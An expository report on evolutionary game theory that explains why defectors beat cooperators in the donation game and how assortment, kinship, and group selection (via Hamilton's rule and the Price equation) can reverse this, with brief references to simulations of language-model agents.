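# When cooperators survive competition with defectors: conditions from evolutionary game theory, and whether AI agents meet them

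## Why defectors win unless something is added

Evolutionary game theory is a branch of mathematics that studies which behaviours spread through a population when the more successful ones leave more copies. Biologists developed it in the 1970s, and economists and computer scientists now use it too. Much of the work is on how helping others to one's own disadvantage can last when individuals who take help and give none do better. Researchers now study the same problem in AI agents, which in this report are programs in which a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) either chooses the actions or writes the strategy that chooses them. Developers can copy these programs exactly and retrain them often, so the question of which behaviours would spread applies to them too.

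Evolutionary game theory began with the question of why animals of one species often hold back from fights to the death. Before 1973, the usual explanation was that total war would be bad for the species. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, recount how John Maynard Smith and George Price replaced this with an argument about individuals. In their model, a Hawk fights until somebody gets badly hurt, and a Dove backs down. Suppose the prize is worth 2 points and the loser of a fight loses 4 points. Two Hawks then average −1 each, two Doves average 1 each, and a Hawk that meets a Dove takes the full 2 while the Dove gets nothing. Each type does better than the other when it is rare, so with these numbers the population settles at half Hawks and half Doves. Some animals therefore keep holding back even though none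 of them acts for the good of the species.

Ordinary game theory is about what a rational player should choose. Maynard Smith and Price instead treated the payoff as fitness, the rate at which a type leaves copies of itself, so their players don't need to reason.

### The donation game

The simplest model of the puzzle about helping is the donation game. Two players meet. A cooperator pays a cost c so that the partner gains a benefit b, with b larger than c. A defector pays nothing and keeps whatever it receives. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are:

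| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| A defector earns | 3 | 0 |

The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the donation game, defecting saves exactly the cost of helping, which is 1 in either column. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) treats the game as the benchmark for theories of cooperation. A population's average payoff equals (b − c) times the rate at which its members cooperate, so the average payoff as a percentage of b − c is also the percentage of cooperation.

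In a large, well-mixed population, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, whatever their type. If a share x of the population cooperates, any player meets a cooperator with probability x. A cooperator then earns bx − c on average and a defector earns bx, so defectors always earn c more. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn 1.7 and defectors 2.7 when nine players in ten cooperate. When half cooperate, cooperators earn 0.5 and defectors 1.5.

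The replicator dynamics turn this gap into a forecast. They are an equation under which a type's share grows in proportion to its current size and to the difference between its payoff and the population average. The average here is (b − c)x. Subtracting it from the cooperators' payoff gives

bx − c − (b − c)x = −c(1 − x),

and multiplying by the cooperators' share x gives the rate of change of x:

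dx/dt = −c·x(1 − x).

The cooperators' share falls in every mixture of the two types. The decline is slow when either type is rare and fastest when the two are equally common. With c = 1, a population that starts with 99% cooperators has 1% left after about nine units of time, and its average payoff has dropped from 1.98 to 0.02. The benefit b does not appear in the equation, because defectors in a well-mixed population receive as much help as cooperators do. Making help a hundred times more valuable would therefore not slow the decline.

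### What counts as reproduction

The equation can describe imitation as well as reproduction. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, interpret it both ways. In the first interpretation, genes carry the strategies and successful types have more offspring. The same equation follows if people instead imitate those who are doing better, with a probability that rises with what they expect to gain.

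Strategies can also spread through redeployment in software, where agents have no offspring in the ordinary sense but people can start more of the same kind. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates a population of users who each run an AI assistant. A user looks at a random peer and may copy that peer's "genotype", which is a choice of language model plus the attitude the user prompts it to adopt.

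In *The units of selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) named three requirements for selection: individuals differ in some trait, the trait affects how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in that trait. In the donation game, some players help and others do not, their payoffs determine their reproductive success, and copies of defectors defect. If any of these conditions is missing, the forecast above no longer holds. For example, if copies of defectors were no more likely to defect than anyone else, the defectors' higher payoffs would not make defection more common in the next generation.

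Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, thinks Lewontin's summary is the one people cite most often, and part of its appeal is that it mentions no particular material or mechanism. Using it outside biology is still contentious. Schoenmakers, Reydon and Kirschning (2024), in *Evolution at the Origins of Life?*, review the objections to treating business firms as an evolving population. Critics say that firms are only a set of similar things, without the common descent and reproductive ties that hold a biological population together. Other theorists want to loosen the requirements. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* presents a theory in which variation that affects fitness and some form of memory are enough. Whether AI systems qualify is a separate question that depends on who or what does the copying.

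### Four meanings of "persist"

Claims that cooperation "can evolve" or "survives" can refer to at least four different results, and a mechanism that produces one may not produce the others.

| What cooperators manage | What it takes | Donation game, well-mixed |
|---|---|---|
| They resist rare defectors | Among cooperators, a cooperator earns more than a lone defector | No: 2 against 3 |
| They invade when rare | Among defectors, a lone cooperator earns more than a defector | No: −1 against 0 |
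| They coexist with defectors | Each type earns more than the other when it is the rare one | No: defectors always earn more |
| They take over a finite population more often than chance predicts | A lone cooperator's descendants end up as the whole population with a probability above 1/N, where N is the population's size | No: the probability is below 1/N |

A strategy that resists rare defectors comes close to being evolutionarily stable in Maynard Smith and Price's sense, which means that no rare alternative can invade it once it is common. A common strategy resists a rare one if it earns more against itself than the rare one earns against it. If those payoffs are equal, the common strategy must earn more against the rare one than the rare one earns against itself. Stability always depends on which alternatives are available, so a strategy that resists plain defectors may still be invaded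 by a subtler one.

A strategy can be stable once it is common but unable to spread when it is rare. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters who pursue a stag together do best and a hunter who pursues it alone does worst. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, use a version where cooperators take over a large population if they start as more than half of it and die out if they start as less. The Hawk-Dove game is the opposite case, since each strategy can invade the other and neither is stable.

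In a finite population, chance also affects which type takes over. If payoffs made no difference, each of the N individuals would have a 1/N chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole population, so 1/N is the baseline for judging whether selection favours such a takeover, called fixation. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* shows that, for any finite population size, there are plausible cases in which selection opposes a newcomer's invasion while it is rare but still raises its chance of fixation above 1/N. In the classification of *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities*, selection favours cooperation only if a lone cooperator's chance of fixation is above 1/N and a lone defector's is below it. If both are above 1/N, neither type is secure against replacement by the other.

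In a finite population without new mutations, chance eventually eliminates one of the coexisting types. But Traulsen and Hauert note that the average time this takes grows exponentially with population size, so a large mixed population can look permanent in practice.

### Two copying rules

Simulating a finite population requires a rule for who copies whom. Two rules are common in both the older theory and recent experiments on language models.

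The Moran process comes from population genetics. At each step it copies one individual, chosen with probability proportional to fitness, and puts the copy in place of an individual removed at random. Because payoffs can be negative but probabilities can't, modellers usually define fitness as a weighted average of the payoff and a fixed baseline. The weight on the payoff is called the intensity of selection. Take 12 players, six of each type, with b = 3 and c = 1. With a weight of 0.1 on the payoff and 0.9 on a baseline of 1, the next individual copied is a cooperator about 47% of the time. This slight disadvantage accumulates over many steps. Without mutation, the process runs until only one type is left. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) uses this set-up, with 12 agents playing strategies written by language models and 500 runs for each condition.

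The Fermi rule, which borrows a function from statistical physics, is a model of imitation. Two individuals meet at random, and one of them considers copying the other. The probability that it does so is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is how much more the other one earns and β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0 payoffs are irrelevant and the decision is a coin toss. At very high β the player always copies whoever earns more, however small the difference. In between, people sometimes copy the less successful, which gives cooperators an occasional lucky run.

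Traulsen and colleagues derived a formula for the chance that cooperators take over by luck. In a finite population the defector's lead is c + b/(N − 1), slightly more than c, because a cooperator cannot receive its own help and so has one donor fewer. The lead is about 1.27 for 12 players and, as *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) points out, does not depend on how many cooperators there are. At β = 1, a cooperator who considers copying a defector does so 78% of the time, while a defector who considers copying a cooperator does so 22% of the time. A single cooperator among 11 defectors then has roughly a one in 1.7 million chance of taking over, compared with 1 in 12 under pure chance. A single defector among 11 cooperators has a 72% chance. Cooperators have a real prospect only when selection is very weak. At β = 0.01, the lone cooperator's chance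 is 7.8%, just under the 8.3% expected from pure chance.

Both *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* and *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of language models in a game about averting a shared loss, set β to 1. But the strength of selection also depends on the size of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten without changing β makes selection ten times as strong, so it is hard to use β to compare results from different games.

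Copying the most successful player is also different from maximizing one's own payoff. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) shows how much the two can differ in a public goods game, where players may contribute to a pot that is multiplied by some factor and then shared equally. With eight players and a factor of ten, each unit a player contributes returns 1.25 to that player, so contributing is profitable whatever the others do. But a free rider gets the same share of the pot and also keeps the unit they didn't contribute, so a player who imitates the most successful player will copy a free rider.

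Foster and colleagues prove that under either copying rule, if every defector out-earns every cooperator and random switching has no bias towards one action, cooperators average at most half the population in the long run. The average is exactly half when all payoffs are equal, and a payoff lead for defectors can only lower it. This limit does not apply if players instead compare their payoff with what they would earn by switching. Defection can therefore win under imitation even when individuals face no dilemma, so universal defection in a simulation of copying does not by itself show that they faced one.

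### What the baseline leaves out

All these models assume that only the game makes one type grow faster than another. Tarnita and Traulsen think this is so often false in nature that the standard forecast has misled people. In their worked example, defectors living alone grow at a rate of 1 until crowding stops them at a density of 1/4. A few cooperators who arrive at that point lose 1.25 from their growth rate through contact with the defectors. If they would otherwise grow at a rate of 1 too, they die out, as the replicator dynamics predict. If they would otherwise grow at a rate above 1.25, they increase and the two types coexist, even though the payoffs in the game rank the same. Tarnita and Traulsen would no longer call this a prisoner's dilemma. Something similar could easily happen with AI agents, since users may choose a model for its price or programming skill, regardless of how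 it treats other agents.

Such side advantages are a matter of luck, so most of the literature looks for conditions within the game itself that let cooperators survive. The broadest candidate is assortment, meaning that cooperators are more likely than defectors to meet cooperators, most familiarly through kinship. Competition between groups may help, because groups of cooperators earn higher payoffs than groups of defectors. Repeated meetings let players respond in kind, reputation lets third parties do so, and punishment lowers the payoff from defecting. Tags, visible marks that players can use to decide whom to help, might let cooperators find each other, provided defectors cannot fake them. Mathematical theory can establish what each condition requires of b and c. Evidence on whether real populations meet those requirements comes from experiments with microbes, animals, people and, recently,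 language-model agents, and from the still limited record of AI agents interacting in systems that people use.

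## Theory of assortment and kinship

Under assortment, cooperators receive more help than defectors do, unlike in a well-mixed population. In the usual model, an individual meets someone of its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process with exponential fitness* (Cooney, Allen and Veller, 2015) credits this model to Alan Grafen, who published it in 1979. William Hamilton had analysed several games with the same structure in 1971.

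### When cooperators do better

Suppose a share x of the population cooperates. A cooperator then meets a cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector does so with probability (1 − r)x. The two probabilities differ by r, however common cooperators are. Each meeting with a cooperator is worth b, so cooperators receive r·b more help than defectors on average, and they pay c for the help they give. They do better exactly when

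r·b > c.

The replicator dynamics become

dx/dt = (r·b − c)·x(1 − x),

which reduces to the well-mixed equation when r is 0. The size of the benefit had no effect there. It matters now because some of the help goes to cooperators in particular.

With b = 3 and c = 1, r has to be above 1/3. When half the population cooperates, the average payoffs are:

| r | A cooperator earns | A defector earns |
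|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

Because the condition doesn't depend on x, cooperators earn more than defectors at every frequency once the threshold is exceeded. They can invade when rare, resist invasion by rare defectors, and replace defectors instead of coexisting with them.

The result also holds in finite populations. Cooney and colleagues use a Moran process in which fitness is e^(β × payoff), where β is again the intensity of selection. By their formula for the donation game, a lone cooperator's chance of fixation is e^(β(N − 1)(r·b − c)) times that of a lone defector. With 12 players, β = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the cooperator's chance is 10.8% and the defector's is 6.2%, compared with 8.3% expected from pure chance.

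In other games the switch from defection to cooperation is less abrupt. Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza showed in 1982 that a broad class of cooperative dilemmas has two thresholds. Above the higher one, cooperation is the only evolutionarily stable strategy, and below the lower one, defection is stable. In the donation game both thresholds equal c/b. They differ in a prisoner's dilemma where two cooperators earn 5 each, two defectors earn 3 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 7 while the cooperator earns 2. In that game defection is stable when r is below 1/3, and cooperation is stable when r is above 1/2. At r = 0.4 each type can invade the other, and the population settles at one-third cooperators.

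### Assortment without shared genes

Bergstrom (2003), in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, calls the difference between the two meeting probabilities the index of assortativity. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, state the requirement more broadly. On average, cooperators must receive enough more help from others than defectors do to make up for what they lose by helping. The helpers don't have to carry the same gene as those they help.

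Their thought experiment concerns bacteria in which either of two genes, A or B, makes a cell produce a useful enzyme at its own expense. An experimenter always pairs A carriers with B carriers, and pairs cells that have neither gene with each other. No A carrier helps another A carrier, yet both genes spread and the defectors die out. Cooperation can spread even if helping is fatal, provided that carriers help only with some probability q. A carrier then survives with probability 1 − q and receives help with probability q, so its expected payoff is q(1 − q)b. Cooperation spreads if this exceeds the payoff to a defector paired with another defector.

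Fletcher and Doebeli's accounting also explains why cooperators lose inside any single group. In a group with five cooperators, each cooperator benefits from four others, while each defector benefits from all five. The worst arrangement for cooperators puts exactly one in every group. Every defector is then grouped with a cooperator, but no cooperator is grouped with another, so cooperators lose even if the share they receive of their own contribution exceeds its cost.

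Help can also reach cooperators disproportionately when meetings are completely random, if people copy those they have just met. In the model of Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, individuals pair up at random, play the donation game, and may adopt someone else's behaviour before they reproduce. A defector who receives help and then copies the helper becomes a cooperator with more offspring than usual. Let α be the probability that the person copied is the partner from the game, and T the probability that the copying succeeds. If both behaviours are equally easy to copy, cooperation takes over from any starting share when

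b × αT/(1 − T) > c.

If the benefit is three times the cost and people copy only their partners, T must exceed 1/4. If the choice of whom to copy does not depend on the game (α = 0), the benefit has no effect, and cooperation can spread only if it is easier to copy than defection.

### Hamilton's rule

Hamilton published the condition r·b > c in 1964, where r is relatedness, the genetic similarity between actor and recipient relative to the population average. Boyd and Schonmann (2019), in *Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions*, note that his argument also starts from the point that helping fails when individuals interact at random. Relatives are different because they are more likely than other members of the population to carry the same gene.

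*Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) derives the figure of 1/2 for siblings from a simple model of inheritance. Each child inherits from one of its two parents at random, and a share x of parents have the trait. Half the time, a child's sibling inherits from the same parent. Otherwise the sibling inherits from the other parent, who has the trait with probability x. The sibling therefore has the trait with probability 1/2 + x/2 if the child has it, and x/2 if the child does not. The difference is 1/2 for any x. It is 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins. With b = 3 and c = 1, Hamilton's rule therefore favours helping a sibling (1.5 against 1) but not a half-sibling (0.75) or a cousin (0.375).

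Common descent can produce assortment in two ways. Under limited dispersal, offspring stay near their birthplace, so even an animal that helps its neighbours indiscriminately will mostly help relatives. With kin recognition, animals use a cue to direct help towards relatives. A gene that lets its carriers recognize one another, known as a green beard, can also produce assortment without kinship.

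Hamilton's inclusive fitness credits the actor with the effects of its behaviour on relatives, weighted by relatedness. The derivation above instead counts the help that each individual receives. Fletcher and Doebeli argue that biologists have often mistaken these two accounting methods for rival explanations. Both methods count the same benefits, so adding them together would count those benefits twice.

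### Why similarity to everyone does not help

Relatedness has to be relative because defectors also benefit from living among cooperators. If P is the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates, the matching model gives

r = (P − x)/(1 − x).

Suppose 90% of a population cooperates. If 90% of cooperators' partners also cooperate, r is 0 and defection spreads, even though cooperators usually meet other cooperators. If 95% of their partners cooperate, r is 0.5.

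A population of clones is the extreme case. A mutant defector is almost identical to everyone else in it. Its neighbours help it as much as they help each other, and it avoids the loss of fitness from helping, so it spreads. Cloning protects cooperation only when the mutant's descendants end up mostly with one another and so receive less help than the rest. This condition also matters for software that people copy exactly.

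In its general form, r is the slope of the line that best predicts the partner's trait from one's own, which equals the covariance of the two traits divided by the variance of one's own. *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* applies this definition to simulated groups of moving individuals. The model does not preset r, so the researchers calculated it from the groups that formed. Cooperators increased when r·b exceeded c. The slope can be negative if cooperators meet cooperators less often than defectors do. It is undefined in a uniform population, because there is no variation for selection to act on.

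### When relatives are also competitors

Limited dispersal keeps relatives close enough to help each other, but it also makes them compete for the same food and breeding places. In 1992 Peter Taylor showed that these two effects cancel exactly in a simple model.

In the model, the population lives in patches with N breeding places each. Adults breed once and die. Each of their offspring moves to a distant patch with probability d, and the young in each patch then compete for its N places. A helper gives up c offspring of its own and adds b offspring to the patch's total, spread evenly over all N adults, including itself.

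Let R be the relatedness between a helper and a random adult in its patch, again including itself. If there were no local competition, helping would spread when R·b > c. But the b − c additional offspring take places from others. An additional offspring stays at home with probability 1 − d, and the rival whose place it takes is native to the patch with the same probability. The net effect of helping is therefore

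R·b − c − (1 − d)²·R·(b − c).

Lower dispersal raises R, but it also raises the loss to competition. The value of R itself depends on dispersal. A random adult in the patch is the helper with probability 1/N, and any other adult is related to the helper only if both grew up there, so

R = 1/N + (1 − 1/N)(1 − d)²·R.

Substituting this into the net effect gives a positive number multiplied by (b/N − c). Helping therefore spreads only if b/N > c, that is, if the helper's own share of the benefit exceeds the cost. This condition does not depend on the dispersal rate, so keeping relatives together does not help cooperation spread.

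With patches of four, b = 3 and c = 1, helping fails whether 10% of offspring disperse or all of them do. At 10%, R is about 0.64 and R·b is 1.9, nearly twice the cost, but subtracting the cost and a further 1.03 for competition leaves a net effect of −0.12. If all offspring disperse, R falls to 0.25 and the net effect is −0.25.

The cancellation depends on the number of breeding places being fixed. If patches with more helpers can support more breeders, the extra offspring displace fewer relatives. With no displacement, the net effect at 10% dispersal would be +0.91. The cancellation also fails if relatives help each other while young and scatter before they compete, or if animals can pick out their closest kin among their neighbours. Biologists have since tested the effect of local competition in bacteria.

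Doncaster, Jackson and Watson (2013) argue in *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* that altruism doesn't need special conditions to overcome competition, because competition affects defectors too. In their models, costly altruism can evolve with almost no kin structure in environments that pit defectors against each other. This doesn't contradict the condition r·b > c for the donation game, because two defectors in that game do each other no harm. Their result is closer to Tarnita and Traulsen's example, where something outside the game changes which type grows faster.

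### The dispute over the rule's generality

Biologists agree that Hamilton's rule works when costs and benefits add up, as in the donation game, but disagree about how far it extends beyond that. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward Wilson wrote in *Nature* that "Hamilton's rule almost never holds". The next year more than a hundred biologists, led by Patrick Abbot, replied that inclusive fitness "is as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself". Van Veelen (2025) quotes both statements in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* and argues that the debate has lasted so long because biologists mostly discuss whether the rule is correct, and too rarely whether its terms mean anything.

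The critics are right that Hamilton's rule can fail if b and c are fixed in advance, as a game with synergy shows. A cooperator loses 1 to give its partner 2, and when both cooperate, each gets an extra 1. Let r be 0.25. Adding up the payoffs directly, cooperators get higher payoffs than defectors only if they make up more than a third of the population. If b and c are the 2 and the 1 in the rules of the game, r·b is 0.5, which is less than c, so by Hamilton's rule cooperation should always decline. That is wrong whenever cooperators are above one-third. Counting the extra 1 as part of b doesn't fix the error, because r·b is then 0.75, still less than c.

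The rule's defenders define b and c differently. They fit a linear regression that predicts an individual's number of offspring from its own genes for cooperation and its partner's. The slope for the partner's genes is b, and the slope for the individual's own genes is −c. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule*, derive this version from the Price equation, a general identity for evolutionary change. With these definitions, r·b exceeds c exactly when selection is increasing the trait, whatever the game. In the synergy example:

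| Share of cooperators | Fitted b | Fitted c | r·b | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.26 | 0.74 | 0.57 | declines |
| 90% | 2.74 | 0.26 | 0.69 | spreads |

The fitted rule predicts the correct direction in both rows. But the fitted cost falls by almost two-thirds from the first row to the second, even though the actual cost of helping is 1 in both.

The regression version of Hamilton's rule is fully general, but that generality limits its use. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, points out that one has to know how the trait's frequency changed before fitting the regression, so the rule cannot predict the change. Allen is not a neutral party, having written an earlier critique with Nowak and Wilson, but the point is sound. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, observes that the regression version covers all natural selection, even cases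 where r is 0, which leaves room for debate about what it explains.

Van Veelen shows that always being correct does not even set the regression version apart. A regression that leaves out the partner altogether also yields a rule that always gets the direction right, and so does one with an added term for joint cooperation. He would choose the version whose coefficients stay the same as the population changes. For the synergy example, that is

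r × 2 + [r + (1 − r)x] × 1 > 1.

Here the benefit stays at 2 and the synergy and cost both stay at 1, and the formula gives the correct threshold of one-third. Without the synergy term, it reduces to Hamilton's rule. Van Veelen concludes that biologists should stop asking whether Hamilton's rule holds and find out how fitness depends on the behaviour of both partners. Allen thinks this describes selection better, but notes that it does not predict the outcome either.

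Some defences of inclusive fitness are more modest than the 2011 reply. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (2019) concedes that the concept is undefined to the extent that effects are not additive. According to *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (2013), Hamilton himself valued his rule as an overview for cases where r, b and c are hard to estimate, and always regarded population genetics as the primary truth.

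### Which motives assortment favours

All these models let selection act on behaviour directly. Alger and Weibull instead ask which motives would evolve. In their model people choose what to do according to their preferences, which their partners can't see, and the resulting material payoffs determine which preferences spread. A person with the preferences they call *Homo moralis* maximizes

(1 − m) × her actual payoff + m × the payoff she would get if her partner acted as she does.

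She is purely selfish at m = 0, and at m = 1 she follows something close to Kant's principle of acting only as one could want everyone to act. In the donation game, cooperating lowers the first part by (1 − m)c and raises the second by m(b − c), so she cooperates when m·b > c.

Alger and Weibull proved that, when best replies are unique, preferences with m equal to the degree of assortment are evolutionarily stable against all preferences that lead to different behaviour. Preferences that make a whole population behave differently are unstable, provided that for each available strategy there is a possible newcomer committed to it. With b = 3 and c = 1, the stable preferences produce cooperation at r = 0.5 and defection at r = 0.2.

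In the proof, a rare newcomer meets another newcomer with probability r and a resident otherwise, so its average payoff is (1 − r) times what its strategy earns against the residents' strategy, plus r times what it earns against itself. Residents with m = r already maximize this quantity, so no newcomer can do better against them. Selfishness can still survive where it leads to the same actions, as in the donation game when r is below c/b.

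Assortment of this kind doesn't require kinship. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, business students sometimes pick up new ethical views from a teacher and later form partnerships, half of them with classmates. If a new teaching influences an average of 40 students in a class of 100, the degree of assortment is about 0.2. Because m depends on who meets whom, the same person could be fairly moral within the family and selfish in the market. If people can see which group others belong to, and new values start within a single group, the model predicts some morality towards insiders and none towards outsiders.

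Alger and Weibull distinguish these preferences from altruism, which gives weight to the partner's actual payoff. They suggest that selection would favour the moral preferences when the two lead to different behaviour, but the evidence for this is weak. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen gave a counterexample to the theorem in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists* (2020). In *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (2023), they found a loophole in the definition of stability, under which a preference counts as stable if the game has no equilibrium, because there are then no payoffs to compare. They tried closing the loophole in two ways, by changing how players may randomize or take on different roles. In one version, moralists behave differently from altruists, but altruists can invade them. In the other, moralists resist invasion, but any equilibrium among them is also an equilibrium among altruists.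 Behaviour in the donation game does not distinguish the two motives, because an altruist who gives the partner's payoff a weight of r also cooperates exactly when r·b > c.

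## Theory of selection between groups and on networks

Cooperators earn less than defectors within any group, but a group with many cooperators produces more offspring than a group with few. In a population divided into groups, the first effect lowers the overall share of cooperators and the second raises it. In 1972 George Price published a way to measure the two effects separately.

### The Price equation at two levels

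Take groups of equal size. Let p be the share of cooperators in a group, Δp the change in that share over one generation, and w the average number of offspring per member, divided by the average for the whole population. In the compact form used in *The Price Equation Program*, the change in the cooperators' overall share is

Cov(w, p) + E(w × Δp).

Cov(w, p) is the covariance between a group's success and its share of cooperators. It measures selection between groups and is positive when groups with more cooperators leave more offspring. E(w × Δp) is the average change in the share of cooperators within groups, weighted by each group's success. It measures selection within groups and is negative here, because defectors out-reproduce cooperators in every mixed group.

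Suppose each cooperator gives up one offspring of its own and adds five to its group, spread evenly over all the members, itself included. If everyone would otherwise leave one offspring, a cooperator leaves 5p and a defector 1 + 5p. Two groups of 100 then develop as follows:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 4 | 1 | |
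| Offspring per defector | 5 | 2 | |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 320 of 420 (76.2%) | 20 of 180 (11.1%) | 340 of 600 (56.7%) |

The cooperators' share falls in both groups but rises overall, because the group with more cooperators contributes 420 of the 600 offspring. Selection between groups adds 12 percentage points to their share, and selection within groups subtracts 5.3. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and microbiologists have since produced it with engineered bacteria.

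The gain is temporary if the groups stay apart. If both keep reproducing by the same rule, the overall share of cooperators peaks at about 64% in the third generation. By then the second group makes up less than 5% of the population, so differences between groups can add almost nothing more to that share, while defectors are still increasing their share of the first group. The overall share of cooperators is back below half by the sixth generation and then declines towards zero.

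If everyone is mixed together and divided into new groups that each have 56.7% cooperators, the covariance is zero and the cooperators' share falls to 49.1% in one generation. Cooperation keeps spreading only if something repeatedly sorts the population into groups that differ enough. In this example, differences between groups must make up more than a fifth (c/b) of the total variation in the trait. They make up 36% at the start, but would make up only about 1% if groups of 100 were drawn at random. Random groups would differ enough only if they had four members or fewer.

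### A model in which groups split

In 2006 Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak published a model in which splitting renews the differences between groups. At each step one individual reproduces, with higher-payoff individuals more likely to do so, and its offspring normally joins the same group. When a group reaches the maximum size n, it sometimes splits in two, and a randomly chosen group then dies out, which keeps the number of groups at m. If the full group does not split, one of its members dies instead. Only individuals reproduce, but groups of cooperators fill up faster and so split more often.

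Selection favours the fixation of a lone cooperator in this model if

b/c > 1 + n/m.

The condition assumes weak selection, many large groups, and splits so rare that one type has taken over each group before the next split. A cooperator's descendants therefore have to win twice. They must first replace the n − 1 others in their own group, each of whom has a payoff lead of c + b/(n − 1), for a total handicap of (n − 1)c + b. Their group must then replace the m − 1 other groups, over each of which it has a lead of b − c. Under weak selection these totals can simply be compared, so cooperators need

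(m − 1)(b − c) > (n − 1)c + b.

This rearranges to b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), which is close to Traulsen and Nowak's condition when there are many groups. With groups of up to 50 members, b/c has to exceed about 1.5 if there are 100 groups and about 3.5 if there are 20. Group size also matters in simulations of selection among strategies written by language models.

Migration makes the condition stricter, because a defector who moves into a cooperative group can take it over. If each offspring moves to another group with a small probability λ, and a full group splits with a small probability q, the requirement becomes

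b/c > 1 + n/m + λ/q.

When migration is as likely as splitting, cooperators therefore need an additional 1 on the benefit-to-cost ratio.

Traulsen and Nowak doubted that kin selection was the right interpretation of their result, and challenged others to derive it that way. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) did so in *Group selection and kin selection*. Because splits are rare, all the members of a group descend from one ancestor by the time groups compete, so relatedness is 1, its highest possible value. Whole groups also compete across the population, so relatives don't compete with each other for the same few places. In Taylor's model, that competition cancelled the benefit of helping. Lehmann and colleagues found nearly the same condition in a second model, where everyone reproduces at once and groups compete in every generation, with the average number of migrants per group in place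 of λ/q. The result therefore requires competition between whole groups, but doesn't require splits to be rare.

### Are group selection and kin selection the same thing?

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, argues that group selection theory and kin selection theory divide up the same quantity in different ways, namely the covariance, across all individuals, between having the trait and leaving offspring. Group selection theory divides it into a part between groups and a part within them, while kin selection theory divides it into the effect of an individual's own behaviour and the effect of its partners' behaviour.

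In the two-group example, relatedness is the share of the variation that lies between groups, or 0.36, counting each individual as a member of its own group. Hamilton's rule then gives r·b = 1.8, which exceeds the cost of 1. Converted to percentage points, the two accounts agree on the total:

| Account | Gain | Loss | Change in cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group selection | 12.0 between groups | 5.3 within groups | +6.7 |
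| Kin selection | 15.0 from help received | 8.3 from the cost of helping | +6.7 |

Gardner concludes that biologists spent decades in a fierce debate "largely over nothing".

The agreement is less complete when the effects of helping aren't additive. *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (van Veelen, 2020) uses the standard example of help that works only if enough others join in. Suppose 18 individuals, half of them cooperators, live in six groups of three. Each cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff, and each member of a group gets 2 units if all three cooperate and nothing otherwise.

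| Groups with 3, 2, 1 and 0 cooperators | r | A cooperator earns on average | A defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 0 and 2 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 3 and 1 | 1/3 | +1/3 | 0 |

Relatedness (r), costs and benefits are the same in both populations, but cooperation declines in one and spreads in the other because they differ in how many cooperators are in groups where everyone cooperates. r misses this difference because it measures only how alike pairs of individuals are. The regression version of Hamilton's rule would give the correct direction for both populations, but only once the outcome is known.

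van Veelen also objects to treating every case of group selection as kin selection. People who share a norm may seek each other out without having inherited it from a common source, and calling them kin stretches the word. This part of the disagreement is largely about definitions. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* observes that most critics compare a broad theory of group selection with a narrow version of kin selection.

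A further objection is that the Price equation can show selection between groups even when group membership has no effect on reproduction. Suppose individuals of type A always leave two offspring and those of type B always leave one, whatever group they live in. If there are two groups of equal size, one 80% A and the other 20% A, the overall share of A rises by 16.7 points, and the equation attributes 6 of them to selection between groups. Those 6 points arise only because one group contained more A individuals. Contextual analysis, another method, tests whether a group's composition affects its members once their own type is held fixed, and it would find no effect here. Gardner replies that contextual analysis treats the individual as the unit of selection throughout, so it doesn't measure group selection in the traditional sense.

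The group account also has practical limits. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, found that a group often can't be assigned a meaningful fitness if its members belong to different classes, such as the castes of an insect colony. He also showed that groups should look designed for their own success only where something, such as clonality, almost eliminates selection within them, so strong selection between groups is not enough.

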